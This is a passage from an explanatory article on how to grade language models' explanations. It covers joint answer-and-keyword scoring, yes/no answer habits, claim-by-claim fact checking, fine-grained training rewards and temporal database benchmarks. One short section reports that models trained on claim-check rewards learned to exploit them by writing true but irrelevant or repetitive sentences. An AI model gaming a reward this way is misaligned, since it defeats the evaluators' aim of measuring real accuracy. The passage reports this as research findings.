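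One experiment suggests that prompt wording explains only a small part of the gap. Oh and colleagues gave the models eight worked examples showing that an explanation should name the book or airport. GPT-3.5's joint accuracy on books rose from 12% to 21%, but its answer accuracy also rose, from 77% to 91%. GPT-4's joint accuracy on airports rose from 20% to 24%. In most cases, then, the models probably couldn't supply the name.

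### Habits that produce right answers

Each yes-or-no question comes in two forms. The basic form asks whether there is such a film, and the correct answer is "yes". The negated form asks whether it is true that there are no such films, and the correct answer is "no". Both forms are about the same real film, so the explanation for either answer should contain that film's title.

Comparing the two forms reveals several habits:

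| Model and subject | Basic form: answer accuracy | Basic form: joint accuracy | Negated form: answer accuracy | Negated form: joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, airports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, books | 77% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4, airports | 68% | 20% | 11% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B, airports | 71% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2, films | 5% | 5% | 100% | 92% |

Llama 2 answered "no" to the airport questions in both forms, denying both that there was an airport at the coordinates and that there wasn't one. Its perfect score on the negated form therefore reflects its tendency to answer "no" rather than any knowledge of airports.

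GPT-3.5 showed the opposite tendency on books. It wrongly answered "yes" to 94% of the negated questions, so it must have answered "yes" to both forms for at least 71% of the books. Much of its 77% score on the non-negated questions may therefore come from a tendency to answer "yes". By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 gave contradictory answers for at least 48% of the airports.

Mistral usually said that there was an airport, whichever way the question was put, so a preference for one word can't explain its scores on the airport questions. But it almost never named the right airport. Every airport in the test exists, so a model that always assumes there is one will get full marks on both forms of the question.

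This is a weakness in the design. Oh and colleagues negated questions instead of adding false details because a question about a nonexistent film has no title to look for. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses a better design for its logic questions. It asks about both valid and invalid conclusions, each in an affirmative and a negated form, so a model can't get a high overall score by favouring one word or one verdict.

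Oh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on data about 3,000 soccer players. Its answer accuracy on airports then rose from 13% to 94% on the basic form and from 0% to 91% on the negated form, but its joint accuracy reached only 9% and 8%. Soccer data can't have taught the model where airports are, so it probably taught the model how to answer questions of this kind.

In these cases the joint score reveals the habit, but it can't when the model can supply the expected fact. On films, Llama 2 again answered "no" to nearly every question. "No" was correct for the negated form, and 92% of its responses to that form also named the right film, so its joint accuracy there was 92%. On the basic form it named the film 53% of the time but almost always said that no such film existed. The negated results alone would make Llama 2 look excellent at these questions. A stricter score would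 count a film only if the model passed both forms, which would leave Llama 2 with at most 5%.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) examines where such habits come from. It compares four models' answers to the same questions in a yes-or-no format and as a choice between two written-out answers. The yes-or-no format produced more negative answers, especially when a model lacked the relevant knowledge. Adding an "I don't know" option usually reduced this tendency, while asking for a chain of thought tended to increase it. The "unsure" option did not help Llama 2 with airports, however, because the model never chose it.

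Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models are inclined to disagree or simply to say "no". On English legal texts, all five models gave more negative answers when a neutral choice was rephrased as a yes-or-no question. Four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, even though "no" then meant agreement. There was no clear pattern in German and Polish.

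Newer models have habits too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas and separately measured their preferences for a word, for a position on the page and for an affirmative verdict. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no preference for the word "yes" but a strong one for the affirmative verdict, and reversing the question alone would not reveal this. Moral dilemmas have no reference answers, so these results don't show how often a habit produces a right answer to a factual question, but they suggest that evaluators should still check for it.

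Some failures on negated questions have causes other than a preference for "yes" or "no". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used open-ended questions and found that when negation ruled out an originally correct answer, models changed it in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. GPT-3.5's errors on the negated form may therefore come partly from difficulty with negation itself.

### Several steps

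For longer chains, Oh and colleagues check the expected value at each step. Their two-step questions ask about the birth decade of a film's director. Their three-step questions go from a soccer player to his club, then to the club's city, and then to whether that city has hosted the Summer Olympics.

On the film questions, explanations often scored higher than answers. GPT-4's explanations contained 98% of the expected directors and birth years, but only 59% of its answers to the basic form were right. It often gave the right year but misjudged whether that year fell in the decade. When the prompt included worked examples with the reasoning before the answer, its answer accuracy rose to 80%, while the share of correct facts stayed at 98%.

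With the same prompt, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 2% to 79% on the basic form and fell from 100% to 6% on the negated form. The share of correct directors and birth years stayed at about 95%. The examples seem to have replaced a tendency to answer "no" with a tendency to answer "yes".

GPT-3.5 got 81% of the basic Olympic questions right, but its joint accuracy was at most 5% at any step. With worked examples, its answer accuracy fell to 59%, but its joint accuracy rose to around 50%. If only the answers were scored, the examples would therefore appear to make the model worse.

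These soccer figures may be unreliable, because some others published with them are impossible. Gemini-Pro, for example, has an answer accuracy of 18% with worked examples but joint accuracies of 66% to 75%. Joint accuracy can't be higher than answer accuracy, so either the table contains an error or the researchers calculated the scores differently without saying so.

A mistake in one step also tends to cause mistakes in later ones. When GPT-3.5 named the right director in response to the basic form, it gave the right birth year 95% of the time, compared with 4% when it named the wrong one. This is unsurprising, since the wrong director usually has a different birth year. Sometimes a model fails at a later step that it gets right when asked separately. Gemini-Pro correctly named Rob Marshall as the director of a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, but wrote that his date of birth was not publicly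 available. When asked separately for his birth year, it answered 1960.

### Is one keyword enough?

An explanation can contain the right keyword and still contradict the answer. Asked whether it was true that DiCaprio and Cameron made no film together in 1997, GPT-3.5 answered "yes" and explained that their only film together was *Titanic*, from 1997. The explanation passes because it contains the keyword, but the response fails the joint score because the answer is wrong.

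The keyword check would miss a mistake in one of the worked examples that Oh and colleagues wrote for their prompts. The question is about an English player who wore number 28 for Burnley in 2019. The example answer correctly names M. Lowton but says he wore number 2. The check would mark both the answer and the explanation as right, although the stated number would rule him out.

A good explanation can also lack the keyword. The film rule assumes that a director made only one film with a given star in a given year, but Francis Ford Coppola released two with John Cazale in 1974, *The Conversation* and *The Godfather Part II*. If the table lists only one, a model that names the other will fail. Oh and colleagues leave it to the database's owner to ensure that the rules hold.

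Names also vary in spelling, so the program uses approximate string matching to accept, for example, "Harry J. Potter" for "Harry Potter". Oh and colleagues decided against using a language model for this because ChatGPT might favour other GPT models.

The main defence of the method is a manual check of 500 random responses from each of the six models. The program judged the explanation correctly in 92.8% to 97.4% of responses, depending on the model, averaging 95.5%. Most of its errors involved self-contradictory explanations, and the rest involved variant names or false details unrelated to the question.

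An error rate of 4.5% can't explain GPT-3.5's 65-point gap on books, but it could account for much of its 5-point gap on films. The average may also overstate the check's accuracy, because many explanations fail so plainly that any method would reject them. Mistral's explanations passed about a fifth of the time across the question sets, so a program that failed every one of them would be right about 80% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues give separate error rates for explanations that passed and those that failed their graph method, but Oh and colleagues don't for their check.

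They also compared the program's judgments with GPT-4's on 15,000 responses per model and found agreement of 88.4% to 97.7%. But they instructed GPT-4 to decide whether the model's explanation and the reference referred to the same thing, without using its own knowledge. GPT-4 was therefore checking much the same point as the keyword search, so the agreement can't show that the rest of the explanation was true.

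Oh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their benchmark checks only for critical keywords, and they leave whole explanations to future work. Huizinga, Wang and Whang (2024) discuss the example of *Star Wars* and its director, George Lucas, in an *Abstracts* interview about the paper. Steven Whang, a co-author of the paper, says that looking for the director's name works in about 95% of cases, but that longer explanations will need tools that can interpret the text. Checking every statement separately is one way to do that.

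Keywords also can't show where a fact came from. The benchmark's standard questions give the model no table, so they test its memory. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) supplies tables from a database of football transfers and plants false values in them to show whether an answer comes from the table or from memory, much as Chu, Liu and colleagues did with false entities.

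## Splitting an explanation into claims and checking each one

A keyword search works only if a database holds the expected fact, and no database covers most of what a model might put in an explanation. A more general method is to break the explanation into single claims and look each one up:

1. Split the text into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
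3. Search a source, such as Wikipedia or the web, for passages about the claim.
4. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. Report the share of claims that are supported.

A language model usually splits the explanation into claims, rewrites them and labels each one. Many systems have only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so they give the same label to a claim that no source mentions and a claim that a source contradicts.

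### FActScore and SAFE

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to biographies written by three AI systems, checking each claim against Wikipedia. A response's score is the fraction of its claims that Wikipedia supports. A system's score is the average over its responses, excluding requests it declined.

In the first round of checking, one group of people corrected lists of claims that a model had drafted from each biography, and a second group labelled the claims. Each biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost about $4 to check. The share of supported claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those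 near the start, a pattern that short-answer tests can't detect.

Min and colleagues then automated the check. Their program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the difference between the program's average score and the human one, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Labelling InstructGPT's claims at random would give a score of 50%, which is 7.5 points from the human score. They also chose the best version of the program for each system. The version that came within 0.4 points for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. Such a program can rank systems fairly well, but computing joint accuracy requires the right verdict on each explanation.

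The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, also splits a response into separate claims but checks them with Google searches. Bang and colleagues explain that this lets it use current information. SAFE's main score, F1@K, combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. K is the number of supported claims a reader would want. If K is 100, a response with 50 claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%. This prevents a model from getting full marks for one safe sentence. F1@K suits long articles better than explanations of short answers, which need only enough claims to establish the answer.

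### One false date among four claims

Take the earlier question about which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. Here are two invented explanations for the correct answer, Michel Temer:

| Claim | Role | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temer was president of Brazil | Required | True | True |
| Four months before 1 May 2019 was 1 January 2019 | Required | True | True |
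| The date Temer left office | Required | "1 February 2019" (false) | "1 January 2019" (true) |
| The year Temer became vice-president | Incidental | "2011" (true) | "2013" (false) |
| **Supported share** | | **3/4** | **3/4** |

Both explanations score 75%, but only the second establishes the answer. In the first, the date is false, so Temer doesn't fit the question.

The scores are equal because the method gives every claim equal weight, which Min and colleagues list among their assumptions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, uses the same formula. A model can also raise its score by adding true but incidental claims. If the first explanation included six more true facts about Temer's life, it would score 9/10 even though the crucial date would still be wrong.

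Under a stricter rule, an explanation passes only if every claim is true. Both explanations then fail, which is too harsh on the second. If only the *required* claims must be true, the first explanation fails and the second passes. A grader can report the second explanation's error separately.

The difficulty is deciding which claims are required. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for small reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The models answered questions about news articles, and a larger model checked whether the article supported each sentence of the reasoning. The researchers also removed steps from the reasoning to identify those most relevant to the answer.

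| Model | Article supports the answer | Article supports every sentence of the reasoning | Article supports every key step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0% | 28.4% | 52.9% |

The choice of rule greatly affects how many responses pass. Many failures under the stricter rule may be harmless, since a sentence that only moves the reasoning along can count as unsupported. But even when the check covers only key steps, far fewer responses pass than give a supported answer.

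### Checking facts that a model recalls while reasoning

Those models had an article to read, but in *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning of a model answering from memory. They collected 100 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash to each of 2,000 questions, half from the SimpleQA-Verified dataset and half from EntityQuestions. One model extracted the factual claims in the reasoning, and another checked each claim with a web search. People who reviewed a small sample of the verdicts found almost no mistakes.

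On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of responses whose recalled facts were all true, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference is because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared responses to the same question, those with false facts were still right less often, but the difference appears to have been smaller.

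So false facts often came with right answers, even in a fairly recent model. But the 26.4% and 32.2% are shares of the flawed responses, not hidden-error shares. If half of the checked responses contained a false fact, for instance, the hidden-error shares would be 39% and 31%.

Most of these facts were probably incidental, because almost all the questions need only one fact and the researchers removed any statement that directly linked the answer to the question. The remaining facts can still help the model produce the answer, even if the answer doesn't logically depend on them. With its reasoning turned off, the model gave the wrong answer when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when the researchers gave it the facts from its earlier reasoning, which listed the other kings.

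But some of the benefit of reasoning does not depend on its content. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning turned off.

They also simulated choosing only responses whose recalled facts were all true. This raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions, so checking claims can modestly improve answers as well as grade explanations.

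### Where a claim check goes wrong

The score depends on how finely the program divides the text. "Temer left office on 1 February 2019" is one false claim. If the program splits it into "Temer left office in 2019" and "Temer left office in February", one of the two is true, and the first explanation's score rises from 3/4 to 4/5. Claims that are too coarse can lower the score. If one claim contains both the date Temer left office and the year he became vice-president, an error in the incidental year makes the required date count as false too.

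A checker can't verify "He left office that January" without knowing who "he" is and which year is meant. *CheckRLM* (2026), a system that checks reasoning while the model is still writing it, extracts claims from one paragraph at a time. It leaves out the earlier paragraphs to avoid noise, but this could make it harder to identify what a pronoun refers to.

Claims that are false together can also pass when checked separately. "George Bush became president in 1989" is true of the father, and "George Bush was born in 1946" is true of the son. A program that checks each sentence alone may find support for both, even though they are not both true of the same person.

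A failed search does not show that a claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. One was that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020. Seven others were unsupported mainly because Wikipedia didn't mention something that would probably have been there if true, such as an actress's role in a well-known film. Three were annotation errors.

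Systems treat missing evidence differently. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool for inspecting a model's reasoning. The tool flags a step as a factual error if the sources conflict or if it finds none. This suits a tool whose users review each flag, but it would exaggerate the number of false claims in a benchmark. Gekhman and colleagues instead discarded responses containing facts they couldn't verify. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may leave out responses about obscure subjects, where models make more mistakes.

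The results also depend on the source used to check the claims. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with passages from Wikipedia. Its counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but its counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of only 0.82. Checking claims without a source is much less accurate. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own biographies from memory, it scored them at 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from people.

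The program can label an outdated claim as supported. For example, "Michel Temer is the president of Brazil" was true in 2018, and a search can easily return a news article from that year. To avoid this error, the program has to add the relevant date when it rewrites the claim and look for evidence about that date.

### True claims that do not lead to the answer

Even if every verdict is correct, the share of supported claims doesn't show whether the claims establish the answer. The cruzado explanation from the knowledge-graph study would score 100%, although it omits the fact that Brazil now uses the real. Two recent studies examine the connection between the claims and the answer.

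*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores the structure of an argument. A small model labels each sentence by its role, such as evidence, claim, qualifier or self-check. Acceptable roles or combinations of roles account for 70% of the score, and the order of the sentences accounts for the other 30%. Moving from evidence to a claim raises the score, and consecutive expressions of doubt lower it.

Across 39 benchmarks and seven models, average structure scores correlated at 0.74 with answer accuracy. That figure is probably inflated, because Kim and Yang tried different sets of good and bad transitions and kept the one that best matched benchmark accuracy. The score also distinguishes individual right answers from wrong ones less well than the correlation might suggest. On a scale from 0 to 1, right answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher on average, depending on the subject.

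Kim and Yang acknowledge that a well-structured argument can rest on a false premise. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to determine whether oxygen is a weaker or stronger oxidant in basic solutions and whether it reacts faster or slower in acidic ones. It correctly concluded that oxygen is weaker in basic solutions. It then answered "faster" for acidic solutions, on the assumption that the extra protons speed up the reaction, and double-checked its argument. The correct answer was "slower", but the response had a structure score of 0.86.

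An answer-only score catches this error because the final answer is wrong, but neither score would catch a false premise that led to the right answer. The two explanations about Temer, for example, have the same structure. GPT-OSS-20B correctly diagnosed a psychiatric case from sound facts but expressed a lot of doubt, and its structure score was only 0.42.

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model's reasoning leads to its answer. They gave six models multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly about history and politics, and translated the responses into English. They then removed the final answer from each response and asked another model which option the reasoning supported. They counted the response as a mismatch if the second model chose a different option from the original model or couldn't choose.

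Averaged over the six models, the mismatch rates were:

| Language | Among right answers | Among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| Korean | 7.9% | 22.5% |

The first column gives the hidden-error share, judged by whether the explanation supports the answer. Ovalle and colleagues emphasise that mismatches were at least twice as common in languages that don't use the Latin script. For right answers, almost all of that difference comes from Korean, while Ukrainian and Arabic were about level with English.

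The Korean result might reflect the translation as much as the reasoning, since a native speaker checked only 30 translations, all from Spanish. The judging model is another weak point. On 24 responses where two people agreed on which option the reasoning supported, the model chose the same option only 62.5% of the time. Mismatch rates were as low as 1% or 2%, so a few judging errors could change the results a lot.

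One of the paper's examples looks like such an error. Each option paired a continent with a description of its economy. The reasoning rejected "Africa, with the lowest growth" and favoured "Africa, with steady growth", but the judging model chose the rejected option.

Ovalle and colleagues also classified the problems in the reasoning. The most common were ambiguous facts (24%), unsupported claims (23%) and illogical leaps (18%). Other categories included contradictions and reasoning that ended with several answers. A claim is "unsupported" if the text gives no evidence for it, whether or not a search would find any, so the 23% is not a rate of false claims. In the Africa example, the model got this label for stating without data that Africa's population was growing fastest, which is true.

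### Rewarding checked steps in training

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the final answer. Like answer-only evaluation, this reward ignores errors in the explanation. If a model correctly answers "Michel Temer" but gives the wrong date for the end of his term, it gets the full reward. Training then makes the whole response more likely, including the false date.

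A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. Each response gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every word in a response gets the same advantage. If that advantage is positive, the model becomes more likely to write all of those words again.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) describes a training method that can treat sentences in the same response differently. A program compares each sentence with the evidence and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the answer reward plus the average of these sentence scores. If a response scores above average, the method flips the sign of the advantage for any contradicted sentence, so training discourages that sentence even when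 the answer is right. It also flips the sign for supported sentences in below-average responses, so training can reinforce a true statement that came with a wrong answer.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, where a model picks the factually correct answer from two candidates. It also rose from 65.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics, but the training included 8,000 mathematics problems, so that gain can't be attributed to the sentence checks alone. Li and Ng also found that the reasoning steps were more factual than after ordinary GRPO, and about as long.

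Nie and colleagues' program also cuts a response where it finds an unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from the last good sentence. Training can then compare two responses that differ only from that point on. The researchers reward or penalise each sentence when the response's answer is right, but penalise the entire response when the answer is wrong.

They compared their method with answer-only GRPO on five datasets where the model has a passage to read. The answer scores below are F1 scores, and "supported" is the share of final answers that the passage supports.

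| Model | Answer score: before | Answer score: answer-only reward | Answer score: checked steps | Supported: before | Supported: answer-only reward | Supported: checked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

The reasoning improved as well. When the DeepSeek model correctly answered questions about news articles, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, and the share of unsupported key steps fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. For Qwen3-1.7B, these shares fell less, from 8.3% to 5.4% and from 7.0% to 4.9%. As the DeepSeek model trained with the answer-only reward, the articles supported its final answers more but its reasoning less. This is good evidence that rewarding answers alone can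 make explanations worse, though only for a very small model.

The resampling seems to matter more than the sentence rewards. Without it, the DeepSeek model's answer score fell from 62.3 to 54.3, and the share of supported answers fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely above the level before training. In this comparison, Li and Ng's method, which has no resampling, gave the same model an answer score of 54.2 and a supported share of 69.5%, and made almost no difference to Qwen3-1.7B.

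Nie and colleagues also argue that false steps do harm later, even when the original answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 turn unsupported steps into new questions, and the DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. But they wrote five candidate questions for each case and kept the one that produced the most errors, which partly explains the high rate. They also say that answer-only training makes such errors more severe, but their results give no sign of this. On these questions, 52.9% of the model's answers were supported after answer-only training, compared with 40.5% before, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original model because the researchers built the questions from its mistakes.

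Models can learn to exploit rewards for checked claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a model can score well on accuracy and detail by writing true statements that barely relate to the question, so its reward also includes relevance. Nie and colleagues found that models wrote correct sentences that added nothing, so they penalised repetition. When Kim and Yang rewarded structure and length but not accuracy, the model produced well-organised reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Adding a reward for the right answer largely solved the problem.

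Declining to answer is another way to avoid false claims. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for the share of claims in its reasoning that are supported, and also gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On 300 SimpleQA questions, training reduced a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of right answers was five both before and after training.

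A refusal is better than a false answer, so this is an improvement, but the model didn't get any more questions right. The claim checks may not have contributed much either. TruthRL, a method that encourages models to decline when they are uncertain but doesn't check their reasoning, reduced the same model's wrong answers to 61.0%. The difference between the two methods is ten questions out of 300.

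## Building time-sensitive questions with the dates that justify the answer

After a model has written its response, a claim checker has to identify which statements the answer depends on. For questions about time, an evaluator can identify them in advance by building each question around a known date. TDBench, which Kim and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, takes this approach and is the source of the earlier examples about Sweden and Brazil. Like ERBench, it draws its questions from database tables, but its tables also record when each fact was true. A single query returns both the answer and the date that a good explanation should contain.

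### Tables with start and end dates

A temporal database stores old facts alongside current ones and gives each row a period of validity. These rows follow the format of TDBench's table of office-holders:

| Country | Role | Name | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | President | Dilma Rousseff | 1 January 2011 | 31 August 2016 |
| Brazil | President | Michel Temer | 31 August 2016 | 1 January 2019 |
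| Brazil | President | Jair Bolsonaro | 1 January 2019 | 1 January 2023 |
| Netherlands | King | Willem-Alexander | 30 April 2013 | (empty) |

Country and role do not fix a name across the whole table, since Brazil has had many presidents. They do fix it at any one moment. A rule of this kind is a temporal functional dependency, written with a T for time:

country, role →ᵀ name

The rule holds on a particular date if no two rows valid on that date have the same country and role but different names. The table satisfies the rule if this is true for every date.

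Temer's row ends on the day Bolsonaro's begins, so Brazil has two presidents on 1 January 2019 unless the end date is excluded from the term. The problem is worse in a table that gives only years. Kim and colleagues write that the rule gives each country a single office-holder in any given year, but their example table lists Bush from 2001 to 2009 and Obama from 2009 to 2017, so the United States has two in 2009.

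The rules need not concern politicians. Others in the benchmark are:

- athlete, sport →ᵀ team
- country, type of law →ᵀ whether it is legal (for laws on same-sex couples)
- jurisdiction, type of carbon tax →ᵀ status

The database's owner normally supplies the rules, though some programs can search a table for them. A rule can be wrong. For example, the rule for athletes fails if the table lists a soccer player's club and national team for the same period. Kim and colleagues warn that a broken rule can produce several answers to a question that needs one, and they provide code for testing the rules first.

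### How earlier benchmarks wrote their questions

People wrote or annotated many of the earlier time-sensitive questions, and repeating that work whenever the facts change is laborious. *AdapTime* (2026), which tests a method for reasoning about time, describes one such set, TimeQA. Its easy questions depend on dates that a document states outright, while its hard ones need further reasoning.

Other researchers filled in fixed sentences such as "The president of Italy is __". Kim and colleagues compare four template-based benchmarks, which had between 9 and 27 templates. Three covered only one kind of time condition, asking what was true at a given time, and the fourth covered six. All four scored only the answer. *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark for document retrieval, also objects that earlier tests don't penalize a system for using data from 2020 to answer a question about 2010 if its final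 answer is right.

Kim and colleagues list the number of templates in TDBench as "unlimited", which slightly overstates the variety. The set of time conditions is fixed, and the database rules determine what the questions are about, so only the dates and the wording vary freely. TDBench was also not the first to use such a full set of conditions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ChronoQG* that an earlier project, TimelineKGQA, used similar ones to generate questions from a knowledge graph.

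A simpler alternative is to give a language model the table and let it write the questions. Kim and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and 50 rows about office-holders. They asked for questions that didn't mention the year and whose answers differed between 2010, 2019 and 2023, but GPT-4 mentioned years anyway. One question gave away its answer by asking who was president of Nigeria in the year Goodluck Jonathan started his term. For a question about Denmark's prime minister in 2019, GPT-4 gave only Lars Løkke Rasmussen as the answer, although Mette Frederiksen took over that June.

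The faults are mostly ignored instructions and ambiguous years, though Kim and colleagues present this as a case of hallucination. One trial with an old model is also weak evidence about what current models would do. The database method has a clearer advantage in input length, at least for wide tables. It sends the model only the columns needed, which cut the input from 1,288 to 138 tokens (pieces of words) for an 18-column Netflix table, but only from 206 to 161 for a five-column table of leaders.

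### From a row to a question

The procedure has four steps:

1. A program picks the columns from a rule. The left side (country and role) goes into the question, and the right side (name) becomes the answer.
2. It writes a database query with those columns and adds a time condition, using a randomly chosen interval.
3. It runs the query on the table, which returns the answer and the dates needed to justify it.
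4. GPT-4o turns the query into three differently worded questions.

In the Brazil example, the random interval runs for four months and ends on 1 May 2019. The condition is that a president's term ended exactly when this interval began. TDBench writes its queries in SQL, the standard language for databases:

| Part of the query | What it does |
|---|---|
| SELECT name, end | Returns a name and an end date |
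| FROM Leader | Searches the table of office-holders |
| WHERE country = 'Brazil' AND role = 'President' | Keeps only presidents of Brazil |
| AND date(end) = date('2019-05-01', '-4 month') | Keeps only terms that ended four months before 1 May 2019 |

One of GPT-4o's questions is about the president who "finished their term four months prior to May 1, 2019". Four months before that date is 1 January 2019. Only Temer's row has that end date, so the query returns "Michel Temer" and "2019-01-01". The name is the reference answer, and the date is the required time reference.

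The rule guarantees one name at any moment, but a time condition can cover a much longer period. A question about which US presidents left office before September 2000 therefore has many answers. A question can also have no answer, such as who finished a term as US president exactly half a year before 20 January 2001, because Bill Clinton was president until that day. The correct response is then "No answer", and there is no date to check.

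The full benchmark has 9,231 questions. Of these, 2,079 are about who holds a post now or what the current law is, 6,756 use other time conditions, and 396 join two tables. The office-holder, athlete, organisation and Olympic tables come from Wikipedia. The other tables, one of which contains synthetic medical records, come from sources such as the World Bank, UNESCO and the dataset-sharing site Kaggle.

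### Thirteen ways to compare two periods

The time conditions come from Allen's interval algebra, which the computer scientist James Allen published in 1983. Exactly one of its 13 relations holds between any two intervals.

A term can be positioned relative to the chosen interval in 13 ways. It can start before the interval, at its start, inside it, at its end or after it. If it starts before the interval, it can end in any of those five positions. If it starts at the interval's start or inside it, it can end inside the interval, at its end or after it. If it starts at the interval's end or later, it can only end after the interval. The total is 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 13.

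The table gives the date or dates TDBench requires for each relation. The last column shows whether a model could get them from the question alone, judging by Kim and colleagues' sample wordings.

| Relation | The term, compared with the interval | Required date | Available from the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Ends before the interval starts | End | No |
| After | Starts after the interval ends | Start | No |
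| Meet | Ends exactly when the interval starts | End | By subtraction |
| Met-by | Starts exactly when the interval ends | Start | By addition |
| Overlap | Starts earlier, ends inside the interval | Both | No |
| Overlapped-by | Starts inside the interval, ends later | Both | No |
| Equal | Same start and same end | Both | Yes |
| Start | Same start, ends earlier | Both | Start only |
| Started-by | Same start, ends later | Start | Yes |
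| Finish | Starts later, same end | Both | End only |
| Finished-by | Starts earlier, same end | End | Yes |
| During | Starts later, ends earlier | Both | No |
| Contain | Starts earlier, ends later | Both | No |

The last column matters because the date is meant to show knowledge beyond a name. In five of the 13 relations, a model can copy or calculate every required date from the question without any knowledge of the person. The Brazil question uses one of these relations, so a model that guesses "Temer" can subtract four months from 1 May and produce a fully correct explanation. When a question asks about a term that began before one date and ended after another, the model can't work out the start and end dates this way, so a correct pair is much better evidence of knowledge.

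The condition that Kim and colleagues print for "finished-by" appears to contain an error. It requires the term to start before the interval starts and end before the interval ends, but the second part should require both to end together. As printed, the condition covers terms that belong under "before", "meet" and "overlap", and excludes every term that belongs under "finished-by". The sample wording beside it, about a president whose term ends in March 2001, fits the correct version, so the error may be a misprint in the paper and not a fault in the program.

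But that wording gives the end of the term and not the start, so it also fits terms under "equal" and "finish". The wording for "started-by" likewise leaves out the end. As a result, some questions fit more than one of Allen's relations, even though the relations are mutually exclusive.

Strong models have little trouble with the relations in the abstract. On *QSTRBench* (2026), a test of formal reasoning about space and time, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 192 or 193 of 195 questions about Allen's algebra in each of three runs. Applying the relations to ordinary text is harder. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller or cheaper models on labelling the relation between every pair of events in 360 narratives. The best, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right on 75% of the pairs for which it gave a usable label. No model scored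 above 0.07 out of 1 on either kind of partial overlap. A model that fails a TDBench question about an overlap may therefore know the dates but misread the condition.

### Questions about the present

For questions about the present, TDBench uses a special version of "overlap" that requires the term to have already started and have no end date. In the table above, only Willem-Alexander's row qualifies. The query returns his name and the start of his reign, 30 April 2013, which is the only date the explanation needs. Llama 3.1 70B gave a correct response to this question: "King Willem-Alexander, since April 2013."

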